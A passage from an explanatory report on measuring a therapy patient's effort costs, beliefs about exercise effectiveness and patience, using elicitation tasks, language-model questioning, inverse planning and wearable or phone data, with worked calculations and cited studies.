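However, the penalty for a wrong bid is small. If all prices up to about €4 are equally likely, a bid that is off by €1 costs the bidder 12.5 cents on average, and one that is off by 25 cents costs less than a cent. The rules are also easy to misunderstand. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott asked people to price a card that they could exchange for $2. The bids were not reliably $2, which they attribute to mistakes about the procedure.

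Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, repeated the card task online as part of a series of experiments with more than 3,800 people. Errors did not differ according to whether payment was certain, a matter of chance or hypothetical. They were larger when the range of possible prices was wide and smaller when the card was worth more. This suggests that an app could do without real payments if it kept the price range narrow. But the card has its value printed on it, so the experiment tests whether people understand the procedure. A patient might understand the procedure and still not know what a session is worth to them.

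*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) shows that BDM may fail to produce informed bids for products that take effort to learn about. A new patient who has never done the exercises can only guess at their burden, so it would be sensible to ask after a few sessions. In *Monetary, Food, and Social Rewards Induce Similar Pavlovian-to-Instrumental Transfer Effects*, participants practised squeezing a grip before bidding how many seconds they would squeeze it for various rewards. Their bids were measured in effort instead of money, much as the running example counts everything in units of one session's burden.

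### The price of one session

Effort-discounting tasks offer a choice between less effort for a smaller reward and more effort for a larger one. The task adjusts one of the rewards until the person is equally likely to choose either option, which is called the indifference point. In *Domain-general cognitive motivation*, for example, participants could repeat an easy memory task or a harder one, and both paid $2 at first. If someone chose the easy one, its pay fell to $1 on the next question.

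*The cortical oscillatory patterns associated with varying levels of reward* used steps that suit a therapy app. Participants chose between £12 for a long stretch of a tedious task and a smaller sum, at first £6, for one minute of it. The smaller sum moved in halving steps, like the staircase for delayed money, starting at £2.50. For the patient, the options might be $12 for a full session and a smaller sum for resting:

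| Question | Pay for resting | Patient's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 | Session |
| 2 | $8.50 | Rest |
| 3 | $7.25 | Session |
| 4 | $7.88 | Session |
| 5 | $8.19 | Rest |
| 6 | $8.03 | Rest |

The patient switches at about $8. At that point, $12 minus the burden of one session equals $8, so the burden is $4. This matches the last row of the table of three patients, where recovery is worth $40.

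This calculation goes wrong if the app asks about a real session, because a real session also brings the patient closer to recovery. In the example, exercising is worth 0.72 burdens, or $2.88, more than skipping, even after subtracting the burden. This patient would do the session for nothing, and would choose $12 for doing it over any payment below $14.88 for resting. The app would then calculate a burden of −$2.88, as though the patient enjoyed the exercises for their own sake. It should instead ask about effort that doesn't help recovery, such as the same routine with the healthy arm, although this leaves out the pain of exercising the injured one.

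Mehrhof and Nord (2025), in *A common alteration in effort-based decision-making in apathy, anhedonia, and late circadian*, estimated effort and reward weights for each of 958 people from 64 offers in an online game. Players could win two to five points by clicking fast, at anything from 30% of their own top speed for 8 seconds to 90% for 17 seconds. If they declined, they waited just as long and received one point. Without the equal wait, an impatient player would be hard to tell from one who disliked effort. The basic model is

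Value = β_R × R − β_E × E

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + Value)))

R is the reward, E the effort, and α a general readiness to accept. The formula has no temperature parameter because the scale problem would make it redundant. Someone who answers at random gets low weights for both effort and reward. The noise level cancels in the ratio β_E/β_R, which gives the amount of reward that makes up for one more unit of effort.

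In the best-fitting version, disutility grew with the square of the effort. This version's predicted acceptance rates closely matched the real ones (R² = 0.95 across effort levels), but the researchers had fitted it to those same choices. For a harder test, they tested 30 other people twice, about a week apart. Each person's estimates from one session predicted their choices in the other better than the group's average parameters did.

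An earlier experiment with grip force, *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort*, also found that rewards lose value slowly when effort is low and faster as it increases. If shoulder exercises followed the square rule, halving the effort of a session would cut its burden from $4 to $1. An app should therefore estimate the burden of the short routine separately instead of assuming it falls in proportion to the effort.

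Mehrhof and Nord also found that people with more apathy, or less capacity for pleasure, had a lower α, but these traits did not help predict the weights on effort or reward. An app that fitted only burden and reward would have to attribute such a patient's refusals to one of the two, probably wrongly.

A phone version can be short. Hewitt, Norbury and colleagues (2025), in *Day-to-day fluctuations in motivation drive effort-based decision-making*, had 129 people play a similar game of 24 choices up to eight times in two weeks. A game typically took six and a half minutes, and the share of choices in which people took the harder option had an average reliability of 0.78 between games.

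### Questions from a language model

A fixed task can measure only what its designers thought to ask about, whereas a language model can write new questions and follow up unexpected answers, such as a patient's remark that the exercises wake the baby. But if the model improvises, it may ask about things that make no difference, so several recent systems combine a language model with adaptive design.

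*BED-LLM* (2025) applied this to taste in films. One language model questioned another, which played a person whose tastes were described in a hidden paragraph. The first model then recommended films. Across 200 such profiles, its recommendations got higher ratings than those of a model told only to ask good questions. However, a language model also did the rating, and no real people took part. A simulated user who sticks to a written profile is easier to question than a patient who is unsure what they want.

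The 2026 systems differ mainly in what they try to learn. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes asking a new user about whichever criterion reveals most about the pattern linking all their preferences. *GUIDE* (2026) considers many possible sets of preferences, each of which ranks the available options, and picks the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the ranking. *VISTA* (2026) picks the survey questions whose answers should best predict the user's later answers. A target like *GUIDE*'s suits a therapy app, which doesn't need to know whether the burden of a full session is $3 or $4 if the patient would prefer the short morning routine either way.

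It must also decide when to stop. *VISTA* does so when the best remaining question promises less than a set fraction of what the best question promised at the start. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) instead charges for each question. A tool has to match n yes-or-no preferences. It asks about k of them, guesses the others and gets B wrong, which leaves the user with a benefit of

U = n − k − B

A blind guess is wrong half the time, so asking about one preference prevents half a mistake on average, but the penalty for asking is as large as the penalty for a whole mistake. A question is therefore worthwhile only if the answer also improves the guesses about other preferences. The balance changes if the penalty for asking is smaller or the penalty for a mistake is larger, as it may be when the wrong exercise hurts.

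### What people say and what they choose

A system still has to rely on the answers it gets, however well it chooses its questions. Suppose the patient says they would pay $2,000 for a working shoulder, which is 500 times the burden of a session. With the other quantities at their values in the example, the model predicts that they would almost never skip a session. Yet they skip one day in three, which in the same model implies that recovery is worth $40 to them.

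The $2,000 may be inflated, because the patient won't have to act on it and may want to sound committed. Drichoutis and colleagues cite an experiment in which purely hypothetical valuations were higher than those from people who had even a 1% chance of having to act on them. The app can't check the patient's figure with a real auction, because a recovered shoulder can't be sold. Other experiences pose the same difficulty. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* used real purchases to value snacks, but for everyday activities it relied on ratings of how pleasant they would be.

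The other reading is that the patient means it, but something else keeps them from exercising. If recovery is 60 days away and γ is 0.9 per day, $2,000 is worth only about $3.60 today, which is less than the burden of a single session. Doubts about whether the exercises work would reduce that value further. The patient may also have answered on a day when they felt more motivated than usual. Hewitt and colleagues found that people gave more weight to rewards on such days, but any change in how they weighed effort was too uncertain to establish.

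People can also be mistaken when they answer sincerely. Jaffré and colleagues had 58 of their participants squeeze a grip for various fictitious sums of money and also judge efforts that were only described to them. How burdensome people found effort in one task correlated so weakly with how burdensome they found it in the other that the correlation could have been due to chance. The researchers mention that people are poor at forecasting their own feelings, but the tasks also involved different kinds of effort, so this is only a hint that stated burdens may be wrong.

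For a distant health goal, the second reading seems at least as plausible as the first, because ordinary impatience is enough to produce the gap. If the shoulder really is worth only $40 to the patient, an early benefit such as a night without pain probably won't motivate them much. But if it is worth $2,000 and recovery is too far away, the same benefit this week could get them to exercise.

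## Measuring what a person expects their actions to achieve

A patient who badly wants to recover and can wait for it may still skip the exercises because they doubt the exercises work. In the decision model, this doubt is a low transition belief (p in the running example).

An assistant needs the patient's own p to predict whether they will exercise tomorrow, because they act on it. It needs the true probability to predict how soon they will recover if they do exercise. The gap between the two also affects what would help. If the patient expects progress from 20% of sessions and the true figure is 60%, accurate feedback could change their mind, but if the true figure is also 20%, they need better exercises.

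### Asking for a percentage

The most direct method is to ask, "What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that today's session will bring progress?" The app has to define progress, for instance as lifting the arm two degrees higher than before. Since a careless or polite answer costs the patient nothing, economists often pay people according to how close their answers come to what happens. Under a quadratic scoring rule, the app might pay

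Payment = $10 × (1 − (outcome − r)²)

where r is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 for progress and 0 for none. Suppose the patient privately believes the chance is 20%.

| Stated chance | Payment if progress | Payment if none | Average the patient expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.00 | $10.00 | $8.00 |
| 20% | $3.60 | $9.60 | $8.40 |
| 30% | $5.10 | $9.10 | $8.30 |
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

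Patients earn the most on average by reporting the probability they believe, p. Reporting a different probability, r, lowers their average payment by $10 × (r − p)². The squaring is essential because it stops patients from earning more by exaggerating. If the payment fell in direct proportion to the error, a patient who believed the probability was 20% would earn $6.80 on average by answering 20% and $8.00 by answering 0%.

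The rule assumes that people care only about the average payment. A cautious patient may prefer answers closer to 50%, where the payment varies less. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, their best answer is about 26%. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* uses the fixed-prize remedy already suggested for delayed money, so more accurate answers raise the chance of winning the same prize.

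People don't respond to this method as the theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that explaining the binarized incentives made people less truthful and pulled their answers towards the middle of the scale. In an earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), more than 40% of reports were wrong when the incentives were transparent, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the middle, but it uses the original data, so it only checks the analysis.

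Therapy adds another difficulty because patients influence the outcome they are forecasting. Someone who answers 0% and then makes no effort collects the full $10 for accuracy. An unpaid question therefore seems better for an app. Schotter and Trevino (2014), reviewing laboratory studies, conclude that people generally act on the beliefs they report, so the question is worth asking. However, asking can also change behaviour. In a game experiment quoted in *Score Your Beliefs*, asking players for their beliefs changed how some of them played, but only in the early rounds. The question may similarly affect patients who are new to therapy.

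### From a confidence score to a probability

Health researchers more often use self-efficacy questionnaires, which might ask how confident people are that they can exercise when they are tired. *Discovering User Types* (Ankile, Ham and colleagues, 2023) models a therapy patient's decision problem and treats self-efficacy as p, the probability that an action has its intended result. The other possible results share the remaining 1 − p equally.

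A questionnaire score can't be used directly as p, because a confidence of 7 out of 10 might mean a 70% chance to one patient and only "fairly sure" to another. The usual questions are also about doing the exercises, whereas p includes what the exercises achieve. Suppose one patient is 95% sure of completing a session but thinks a completed session has only a 63% chance of helping. Another is 63% sure of completing it and 95% sure that it would then help. Both have a p of about 0.6, although the first doubts the therapy and the second doubts their own ability to complete it. The osteoarthritis trial in which higher self-efficacy was associated with better adherence therefore provides little evidence about whether those patients expected exercise to work.

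An app with many users could calibrate the scores against outcomes by fitting a curve such as

P(progress) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × score)))

If patients who score 3 make progress after 50% of their sessions and those who score 8 after 70%, then b is 0.17, a is −0.51, and a score of 5 corresponds to 58%. *In search of good probability assessors* assesses people's confidence in their own performance by calibration and by discrimination, which is whether they are more confident when they go on to succeed. Calibration alone is not enough, because a questionnaire on which everyone scored 5 could be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling patients apart.

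However, calibration against outcomes gives the actual success rate of people with a certain score, which may not be the rate they expect. If patients who score 3 expect progress from only 10% of sessions, the curve still assigns them their actual rate of 50%, and the app misses the pessimism it was meant to measure. To recover the belief, the app would have to match scores to percentages that the same patients state, or to the choices they make.

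### Learning tasks

Psychologists also study expectations with games in which people learn by trial and error. In a bandit task, named after the slot machine, a person repeatedly chooses between options that pay out with unknown probabilities. A common model of how their expectation changes is

new p = old p + α × (outcome − old p)

where α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. If someone expects a 20% chance and then wins, an α of 0.1 raises their expectation to 28% and an α of 0.5 raises it to 60%.

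The two-step task measures how much people rely on planning rather than repeating choices that were rewarded. In one version, the player picks one of two spaceships. The first usually flies to a red planet and occasionally to a green one, and the second does the reverse. On each planet the player makes another choice, which may win treasure. Suppose the first ship flies to the green planet and the player wins. A player who repeats whatever preceded a win takes the first ship again, but one who plans takes the second, because it usually goes to the green planet. Fitting a model to a player's choices over many rounds gives a weight from 0 (pure repetition) to 1 (pure planning), along with a learning rate and a measure of how random the choices are.

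These parameters describe how a person updates and uses beliefs, but not what the person believes about therapy, because a player starts the game with no opinion about the spaceships, whereas a patient may already have a firm opinion about exercise. Once the app knows the patient's starting belief, it can use the learning rate to estimate how quickly that belief will change. Suppose a patient two steps from recovery puts a session's chance of success at 0.2, and the true chance is 0.6. Their average belief passes the quitting threshold of 0.38 after six sessions with α = 0.1 and after two with α = 0.3. This assumes that people learn about their shoulders as fast as they learn in a slot-machine task, which is doubtful. It also assumes that the patient does the sessions, and a patient who quits first never sees the evidence that would change their mind.

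### Reading beliefs from actions

An analyst who knows what someone wants can use the person's actions to infer what they expect. With the example's default values and τ = 1, a patient who believes p is 0.6 exercises on 67% of days, and one who believes it is 0.2 exercises on 32%. Four weeks of records are enough to tell these two patients apart if the analyst knows their patience, their burden and how much they value recovery. Otherwise, the analyst could mistake low confidence for impatience.

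Experiments with bingo cages come close to this ideal. The player knows the mix of colours in each of two cages and the odds that the experimenter picked either one, sees a few balls drawn from the picked cage, and earns money for naming it correctly. Since the reward is known and involves no waiting, the choice depends mainly on how probable the player thinks each cage is. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, fitted a softmax-type model to such choices by students. As a group, the students won at least 96% as often as a perfect user of Bayes' rule would have. But some gave too much weight to the balls they had just seen, and others gave too much to the initial odds. A patient who started out pessimistic and gave too much weight to that initial expectation would stay pessimistic after several good sessions.

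A person's actions show what they expect only when that expectation affects what they do. In one of the simulated worlds that Ankile and colleagues studied, behaviour changed with the discount factor but hardly at all with confidence. Similarly, without choice noise, the patient who is one step from recovery exercises whenever p is above 0.10, so their record would be the same for a belief of 0.2 as for one of 0.9.

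### Learning what players think a spacecraft will do

Computer scientists had inferred mistaken beliefs from actions before 2018, for example to give students in educational games personalised hints. Those methods chose from a fixed list of possible misconceptions. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for continuous quantities, such as how fast a spacecraft falls. It assumes that people act well on their own beliefs, even mistaken ones. The method works as follows:

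1. Record the person's actions in several tasks whose rewards are known.
2. Guess the person's transition beliefs, T.
3. Give each task its own action values Q, which should satisfy the soft Bellman equation, Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a).
4. Use the softmax rule to calculate how probable these values make the recorded actions.
5. Adjust T and Q together to minimise −Σ log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) × Σ (Bellman error)².

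The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the equation in step 3, and ρ sets how heavily the method penalises it. The first term favours values that explain the person's actions, and the second keeps those values consistent with a single set of beliefs. The method does not use what happened after each action to estimate T, because the person may have expected something else.

The method needs data from more than one task. If a player only ever flies to one landing site, any behaviour can be explained by supposing that the player thinks every button leads there. Data from flights to several sites rules this out, because the same beliefs must explain all of them. Another option is to consider only beliefs in which each button has a result that some button could really produce, as though the player had confused one button with another. In simulated grid worlds, the estimates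 became more accurate as the number of tasks grew, and the restriction helped when the simulated person's beliefs were close to the truth.

In another simulation, the simulated person had wrong beliefs about what their actions would achieve, and a standard method that assumed correct beliefs failed to learn what they wanted. The method succeeded when it was given beliefs estimated separately from tasks with known rewards. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach. The therapy app's exercise log can't be used for the first stage, because it contains just one task, whose reward is unknown.

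In the test with real people, 12 participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites served as a separate task. Players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the method explained their play best by assuming they expected a slower game than the real one. To help them, the software then worked out where the player expected the lander to go after each button press and took the action that would bring it closest to there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

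This is good evidence that the estimates were useful, but weaker evidence that they matched the players' beliefs, which nobody can check directly. The help cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which might make the game easier whatever a player believes. A player may also know how fast the lander falls but be unable to plan quickly enough, a possibility that Reddy and colleagues raise. Their method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, which suits practised players better than new patients.

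In *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, Reddy (2022) later studied mistaken beliefs about the current situation. In another Lunar Lander study, the software learned how each player misjudged the craft's tilt and exaggerated the tilt indicator to compensate. Players then kept the lander more level. A patient using a therapy app might similarly underestimate the progress they have already made.

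### What tennis professionals expect from a serve

Rawat and Rust cite professional tennis as a case where beliefs can be identified because the rewards are known, since a server can reasonably be assumed to want to win the game. The original study, *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen, Rust and colleagues, 2024), examined where servers aimed (to the receiver's left, right or body). Its main analysis covered ten pairings of top men, such as Nadal serving to Djokovic, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves each.

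The researchers estimated the probability that a serve in each direction would land in and win the point, once from the results and once from the server's choices, by finding the probabilities that would make his actual mixture of directions sensible. A server who keeps mixing directions should think they are about equally good, but the results showed that they often were not. By always choosing the best direction, Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to about 92%, at least until Djokovic adapted. The researchers attribute the lost games mainly to mistaken beliefs rather than an inability to plan.

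The beliefs inferred from servers' choices depend on how far ahead the analyst assumes they plan. The researchers compared models in which servers think only about the current serve, about the point or about the whole game. Under the whole-game model, Nadal's choices against Federer imply that he expected to win 64% of his service games, but he actually won 79%. The researchers took this kind of implausible pessimism as evidence against the model. It fitted best for only one of the ten pairings. The two models with shorter horizons fitted best for seven, and a model that doesn't assume optimal choice fitted best for the other two. An app that assumes the wrong planning horizon for a patient could likewise infer pessimism that the patient doesn't have.

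Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) dispute that professionals serve badly. In *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, they analysed nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were close to what the theory of optimal mixing predicts. Anderson and colleagues reply that tests on single points miss small errors that add up over a game. A player who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of games. A reviewer also objected that players may know things the data omit, such as an injury. Anderson and colleagues argue that their own strategies would still win more often on average, but accept that only an experiment on court could settle the question.

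*Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) later compared what players say with what they do. The researchers asked eight college players to name their best targets, marked these on the court with tape and recorded 567 serves. The players said their targets would be the same for first and second serves. Yet in 56 of 64 combinations of player, serve and target, the serves centred further inside the court than the target, generally by more on second serves. The actual centres were also much closer to the calculated optimum than the stated targets were. A coach and sometimes teammates were present when the players chose, so the researchers suspect some wanted to look bold. Patients may similarly claim more confidence than they have if they think their therapist will read the answer.

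### A stated 20% and a recorded 60%

Suppose the patient says a session has a 20% chance of bringing progress, but the app has recorded progress after 12 of their 20 sessions, or 60%. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, because a record at least this good would occur only about 1 time in 10,000 if the true probability were 20%. The true probability is still uncertain because the record is short, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. Progress after three of five sessions would be much weaker evidence against the patient's estimate, because a result at least that good would occur about 6% of the time even if the estimate were correct.

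The app can't yet conclude that the patient is wrong. It may count two extra degrees of movement as progress, while the patient means a night without pain. The patient may also exercise only on good days, in which case 60% is too high for the bad days they have in mind. The record also doesn't show that the exercises caused the progress. If the shoulder also improved after half of the rest days, exercising would add only ten percentage points, and 20% might overestimate its effect.

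The timing of the answer matters too. An answer of 20% given before the first session was a guess, and experience may have changed it since. If the patient says 20% after all 20 sessions, ordinary slow learning is an unlikely explanation, because under the learning rule a patient who started at 10% would still be at 20% only if α were about 0.01. The patient may instead remember the bad sessions better than the good ones, or may not see the app's kind of progress as progress.

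A person's behaviour is further evidence of what they expect. If a patient two steps from recovery believes each session has a 20% chance of moving them one step closer (p = 0.2), they expect to need ten sessions. In the example, the total burden of ten sessions equals the value of recovery, so exercising would not be worthwhile however patient they were. With γ = 0.6, recovery would have to be worth more than about 27 times the burden of a session to justify exercising. If this patient still exercises almost every day, they may value recovery that much, they may be keeping a promise to their therapist, or they may not be basing their decisions on the 20% estimate.

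For now, the app should use the 60% to forecast measured progress after sessions and the 20% as uncertain evidence of what the patient expects. It can also ask how many of the last 20 sessions helped. If the patient says four, they are probably judging progress differently from the app or forgetting some of it. If they say twelve but still give the next session a 20% chance of helping, the app has better reason to think they are too pessimistic.

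## What phone, wearable and computer-use data can add

Every method described so far needs the patient's attention, and a patient who is busy or in pain may stop answering. Passive sensing avoids this problem by collecting data from phones, wearables or computers without asking the person anything. An app can use this data in three ways, some of which work much better than others.

Sensor data can record the states and actions that a decision model must explain. For example, a watch counts steps, a phone logs its location, and an electronic pill bottle logs each opening. The data can also offer clues to a parameter. One might guess, for instance, that someone who spends hours on social media has a high discount rate. An app can also track conditions that might shift a parameter for a few hours or days, such as poor sleep, stress or the time of day.

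### From step counts to states and actions

To fit an MDP, an app needs to know whether the patient exercised or skipped each day, but a watch provides only steps per minute. Step counts don't show whether someone did shoulder exercises, so suppose instead that the patient has a bad knee and the daily session is a brisk 20-minute walk.

Researchers summarise step data in several ways. *11 million days of longitudinal wearable data reveal novel future health insights*, a study of Fitbit users in the American research programme All of Us, uses each day's total steps, its fastest single minute and its 30 fastest minutes. The app also has to distinguish a day without a walk from a day without the watch. In *Daily steps offset risks of sedentary behavior in the All of Us*, a day is valid only if the person wore the device for at least ten hours and took between 100 and 45,000 steps. The app could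 combine that rule with its own definition of a session:

1. If the day is not valid, record it as unknown.
2. On a valid day, count the minutes with at least 100 steps.
3. If there are 20 or more such minutes, record "exercise". Otherwise, record "skip".

| Day | Hours worn | Steps | Brisk minutes | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 15 | 7,200 | 24 | Exercise |
| Tuesday | 14 | 8,900 | 6 | Skip |
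| Wednesday | 6 | 1,900 | 0 | Unknown |
| Thursday | 13 | 5,100 | 22 | Exercise |
| Friday | 12 | 70 | 0 | Unknown |
| Saturday | 11 | 4,300 | 13 | Skip |
| Sunday | 14 | 6,800 | 21 | Exercise |

Total steps would have been misleading here, because Tuesday has the most but the patient may have spent that day on their feet at work. The app may also have been wrong to count Saturday's walk as skipped. The patient may have done the whole walk, but below the threshold of 100 steps a minute because their knee hurt. The app could check its threshold by asking the patient to log sessions by hand for the first week.

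States are harder to measure than actions. The model needs a measure of how far the patient is from recovery, which no watch provides directly. A rising walking pace is a plausible substitute, but a slow day may mean either pain or a walk with a small child. Measures of short-term states also depend on arbitrary cut-offs. *Momentary Physical Activity Co-Occurs with Healthy and Unhealthy Dietary Intake* defines recent activity as the steps taken in the two hours before a phone prompt, and excludes the prompt if the person wore the monitor for less than 60 of those minutes. If they wore it for exactly an hour and spent the other hour walking, the prompt is kept but the steps from that other hour are not counted.

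### When the watch comes off

The week in the table has three days with exercise, two without and two unknown. Suppose this pattern continues for several weeks while the patient remains two steps from recovery, and every quantity except the burden has its default value, with τ = 1. The burden that best fits the record depends on how the app treats the unknown days.

| Treatment of unknown days | Days with exercise | Implied burden |
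|---|---|---|
| Count them as skips | 43% | 2.1 |
| Leave them out | 60% | 1.4 |
| Count them as exercise | 71% | 0.7 |

If the app counts unknown days as skips, it estimates a burden above 1.9, the point at which the model predicts that the patient will give up. An app that mistakes a flat battery for a missed session could therefore intervene when the patient is doing fine.

Researchers commonly exclude invalid days, but this is safe only if wearing the watch is unrelated to exercising, and the two are often related. In *Feasibility and Acceptability of a Smartphone and Wearable Assessment Protocol for Adolescents*, a study of young people with depression, participants wore a wrist monitor for about 17 hours a day. But about a quarter mentioned taking it off for activities such as sports or showering, and 41% mentioned forgetting to put it back on after an activity.

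A small calculation gives an idea of the damage. Let a be the true share of days on which the patient exercises, w₁ the chance that an exercise day is valid, and w₀ the chance that a rest day is valid. The share the app observes is

observed share = a × w₁ / (a × w₁ + (1 − a) × w₀)

Suppose the patient exercises on 60% of days, but only 60% of exercise days are valid, compared with 90% of rest days. The observed share is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.36), or 50%, and the implied burden rises from 1.4 to 1.9. Collecting data for longer doesn't help, because the missing days keep following the same pattern. If the patient instead wears the watch mainly to exercise and the two percentages are swapped, the observed share is 69%, and the app will underestimate how much the exercises bother the patient. An app that also has its own log of sessions can estimate w₁ and w₀ and use them to correct the observed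 share.

The validity rule can cause a similar bias. If a patient's knee hurts so much that they take only 70 steps, the day is marked invalid, like Friday in the table. The rule sensibly removes days when the watch lay on a shelf, but it also removes some of the days when the burden was highest.

In *Do delayed responses introduce bias in ecological momentary assessment*, people were more likely to put off answering a phone prompt when they were active. Each extra ten seconds of vigorous activity in the minute of the prompt raised the odds of a delay by 55%, while each extra ten seconds of sitting lowered them by 10%. An app that asks about pain or stress at random times will therefore get its quickest answers from people who are sitting still.

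Sometimes a person supplies no data at all, and a phone's manufacturer can be the reason. Of 9,450 adolescents with two rounds of assessments in *Associations of Screen Time and Physical Activity With Body Mass Index*, 2,872 had no Fitbit data. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, 1,483 participants agreed to install a logging app, but the researchers obtained logs from only 495, all Android users, because Apple blocked the collection. According to *Objective Smartphone Screen Time Monitoring Among Caregivers of Preschool-Aged Children*, Android still provides timestamped records of phone use, while researchers studying iPhone users often have to ask for screenshots of Apple's own summaries.

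### Guessing patience from a phone

If phone use revealed a patient's discount rate, an app could skip the money questions. Schulz van Endert and Mohr (2020), in *Likes and impulsivity*, tested the link with 101 iPhone users in Berlin, whose average age was about 22. They photographed each phone's list of battery use by app over the previous seven to ten days and gave participants the 27-question Monetary Choice Questionnaire. Participants did not know the study's purpose when they signed up, so they had no reason to change their habits beforehand.

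People who used their phones more were more impatient. Among 101 people, daily net screen time had a correlation of 0.21 with the logarithm of k (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.39). Net screen time leaves out music, television, calls and navigation because people often run these without interacting with the phone. Total screen time had a correlation of only 0.14, which could be due to chance. People who spent more time on social media and games chose the delayed money less often, but time spent on shopping, messaging, browsing and dating apps did not help predict the choices.

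Logging screen time added little to asking participants to estimate it. Although 71% of them overestimated it, their estimates had a correlation of 0.22 with the logarithm of k, practically the same as the correlation for logged time. A later study, *Delay Discounting of Monetary and Social Media Rewards*, found no link between self-reported Instagram time and discounting of money, followers or likes. This is weak evidence against the Berlin result because the study covered only one app. The University of Auckland's *Delay discounting of smartphone use* describes a study of whether choices between using a phone now and later predict real phone use better than choices about money do.

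*Answering the missed call* found that heavy smartphone users discounted money more steeply than people without smartphones, but that three months with a first smartphone did not significantly change impulsivity. The correlation may exist because impatient people are drawn to their phones, rather than because phones make people impatient. If so, a therapy app could still use screen time to help estimate how steeply a person discounts, but it would have no reason to expect that cutting screen time would make that person less impatient.

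In *mPulse Mobile Sensing Model for Passive Detection of Impulsive Behavior*, Wen, Sobolev and colleagues (2021) tested whether they could predict the patience of someone whose data had not been used to fit the model, which Schulz van Endert and Mohr did not do. For 21 days, Wen's team collected call times, battery charging and screen unlocks from 26 people, who also did a short discounting task on their phones each day. From these data they calculated features such as the number of unlocks per hour and how evenly unlocks were spread over the day. They fitted a model to 25 people, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every participant. The model classified daily discounting as above or below the median with an average accuracy of 84%.

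The average accuracy of 84% is less impressive than it looks beside a correlation of 0.21, because accuracy varied enormously between people, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. If the model had been right every day for 84% of people and wrong every day for the rest, the standard deviation would have been only slightly higher, at 37 points. So for a new patient, the model seems likely to be right nearly all the time, but there is a smaller chance that it would be wrong nearly all the time, and the app would have no way to tell which. The daily score also came from only five choices, so many days probably tied at the median, and a model that always guessed the more common label might have done well too.

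Other results from the same 26 people are less encouraging. Of the impulsivity traits measured by questionnaire, the model could predict only sensation seeking in people it had not been fitted to. It also failed to predict how impulsive people said they had been the day before. The University of Oregon's *Study finds minimal link between smartphone use and adult well-being* reports that phone logs from more than 10,000 adults had little connection with mental well-being. That study did not measure discounting, but it is a reason to be careful with striking results from a few dozen people.

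For a therapy app, physical activity is a more natural clue to impatience than screen time. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between delay discounting and physical activity*, combined 12 results from ten studies with 1,782 people in total. More impatient people were slightly less active, with an average correlation of −0.155. In a new population, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.07, so there might be none. Only one of the ten studies measured activity with a sensor. It used accelerometers with about 80 people with prediabetes, and their steps per minute had a correlation of −0.22 with discounting of $100 and −0.27 with discounting of $1,000. These correlations are stronger than the average, but one small study can't establish that sensors do better than questionnaires.

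### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth for one patient

A correlation can be real and still say almost nothing about an individual. If both measures follow bell curves, the chance of correctly placing a person above or below the median is

P(correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the size of the correlation, ignoring its sign, and the arcsine is in radians. Coin-flipping gives 50%.

| Clue to the discount rate | Correlation (size) | Variance explained | Correct side of the median |
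|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity, average of studies | 0.155 | 2% | 55% |
| Net screen time | 0.21 | 4% | 57% |
| Accelerometer steps, stronger result | 0.27 | 7% | 59% |
| Adaptive money task a month earlier | 0.8 | 64% | 80% |

The last row uses the month-long reliability that Ahn and colleagues found for their students.

Suppose ln k has a standard deviation of 1.5 across patients, and this patient's screen time is one standard deviation above average. The best guess for ln k rises by 0.21 × 1.5, or about 0.3, so the best guess for k is 37% higher than for a typical patient. But the standard deviation falls only from 1.5 to 1.5 × √(1 − 0.21²), or 1.47. The screen-time data narrow the 95% range for k from a factor of 19 on either side of the best guess to a factor of 18.

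The same comparison is possible in bits, the unit used earlier to choose money questions. A correlation of r provides −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits, so a correlation of 0.21 provides 0.03 bits. In the simplified example of adaptive design, the best single question had an expected gain of 0.48 bits. The comparison is rough because the two calculations describe different sets of possible patients, but a week of phone logs appears to provide much less information than one well-chosen question that takes a few seconds to answer.

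Several weak clues could add up if they were independent. Ten such clues, each with a correlation of 0.21, would together explain about 44% of the variance. But screen time, unlocks, charging and late nights are unlikely to be independent, because they all reflect how much someone uses their phone.

### Sleep, stress and time of day

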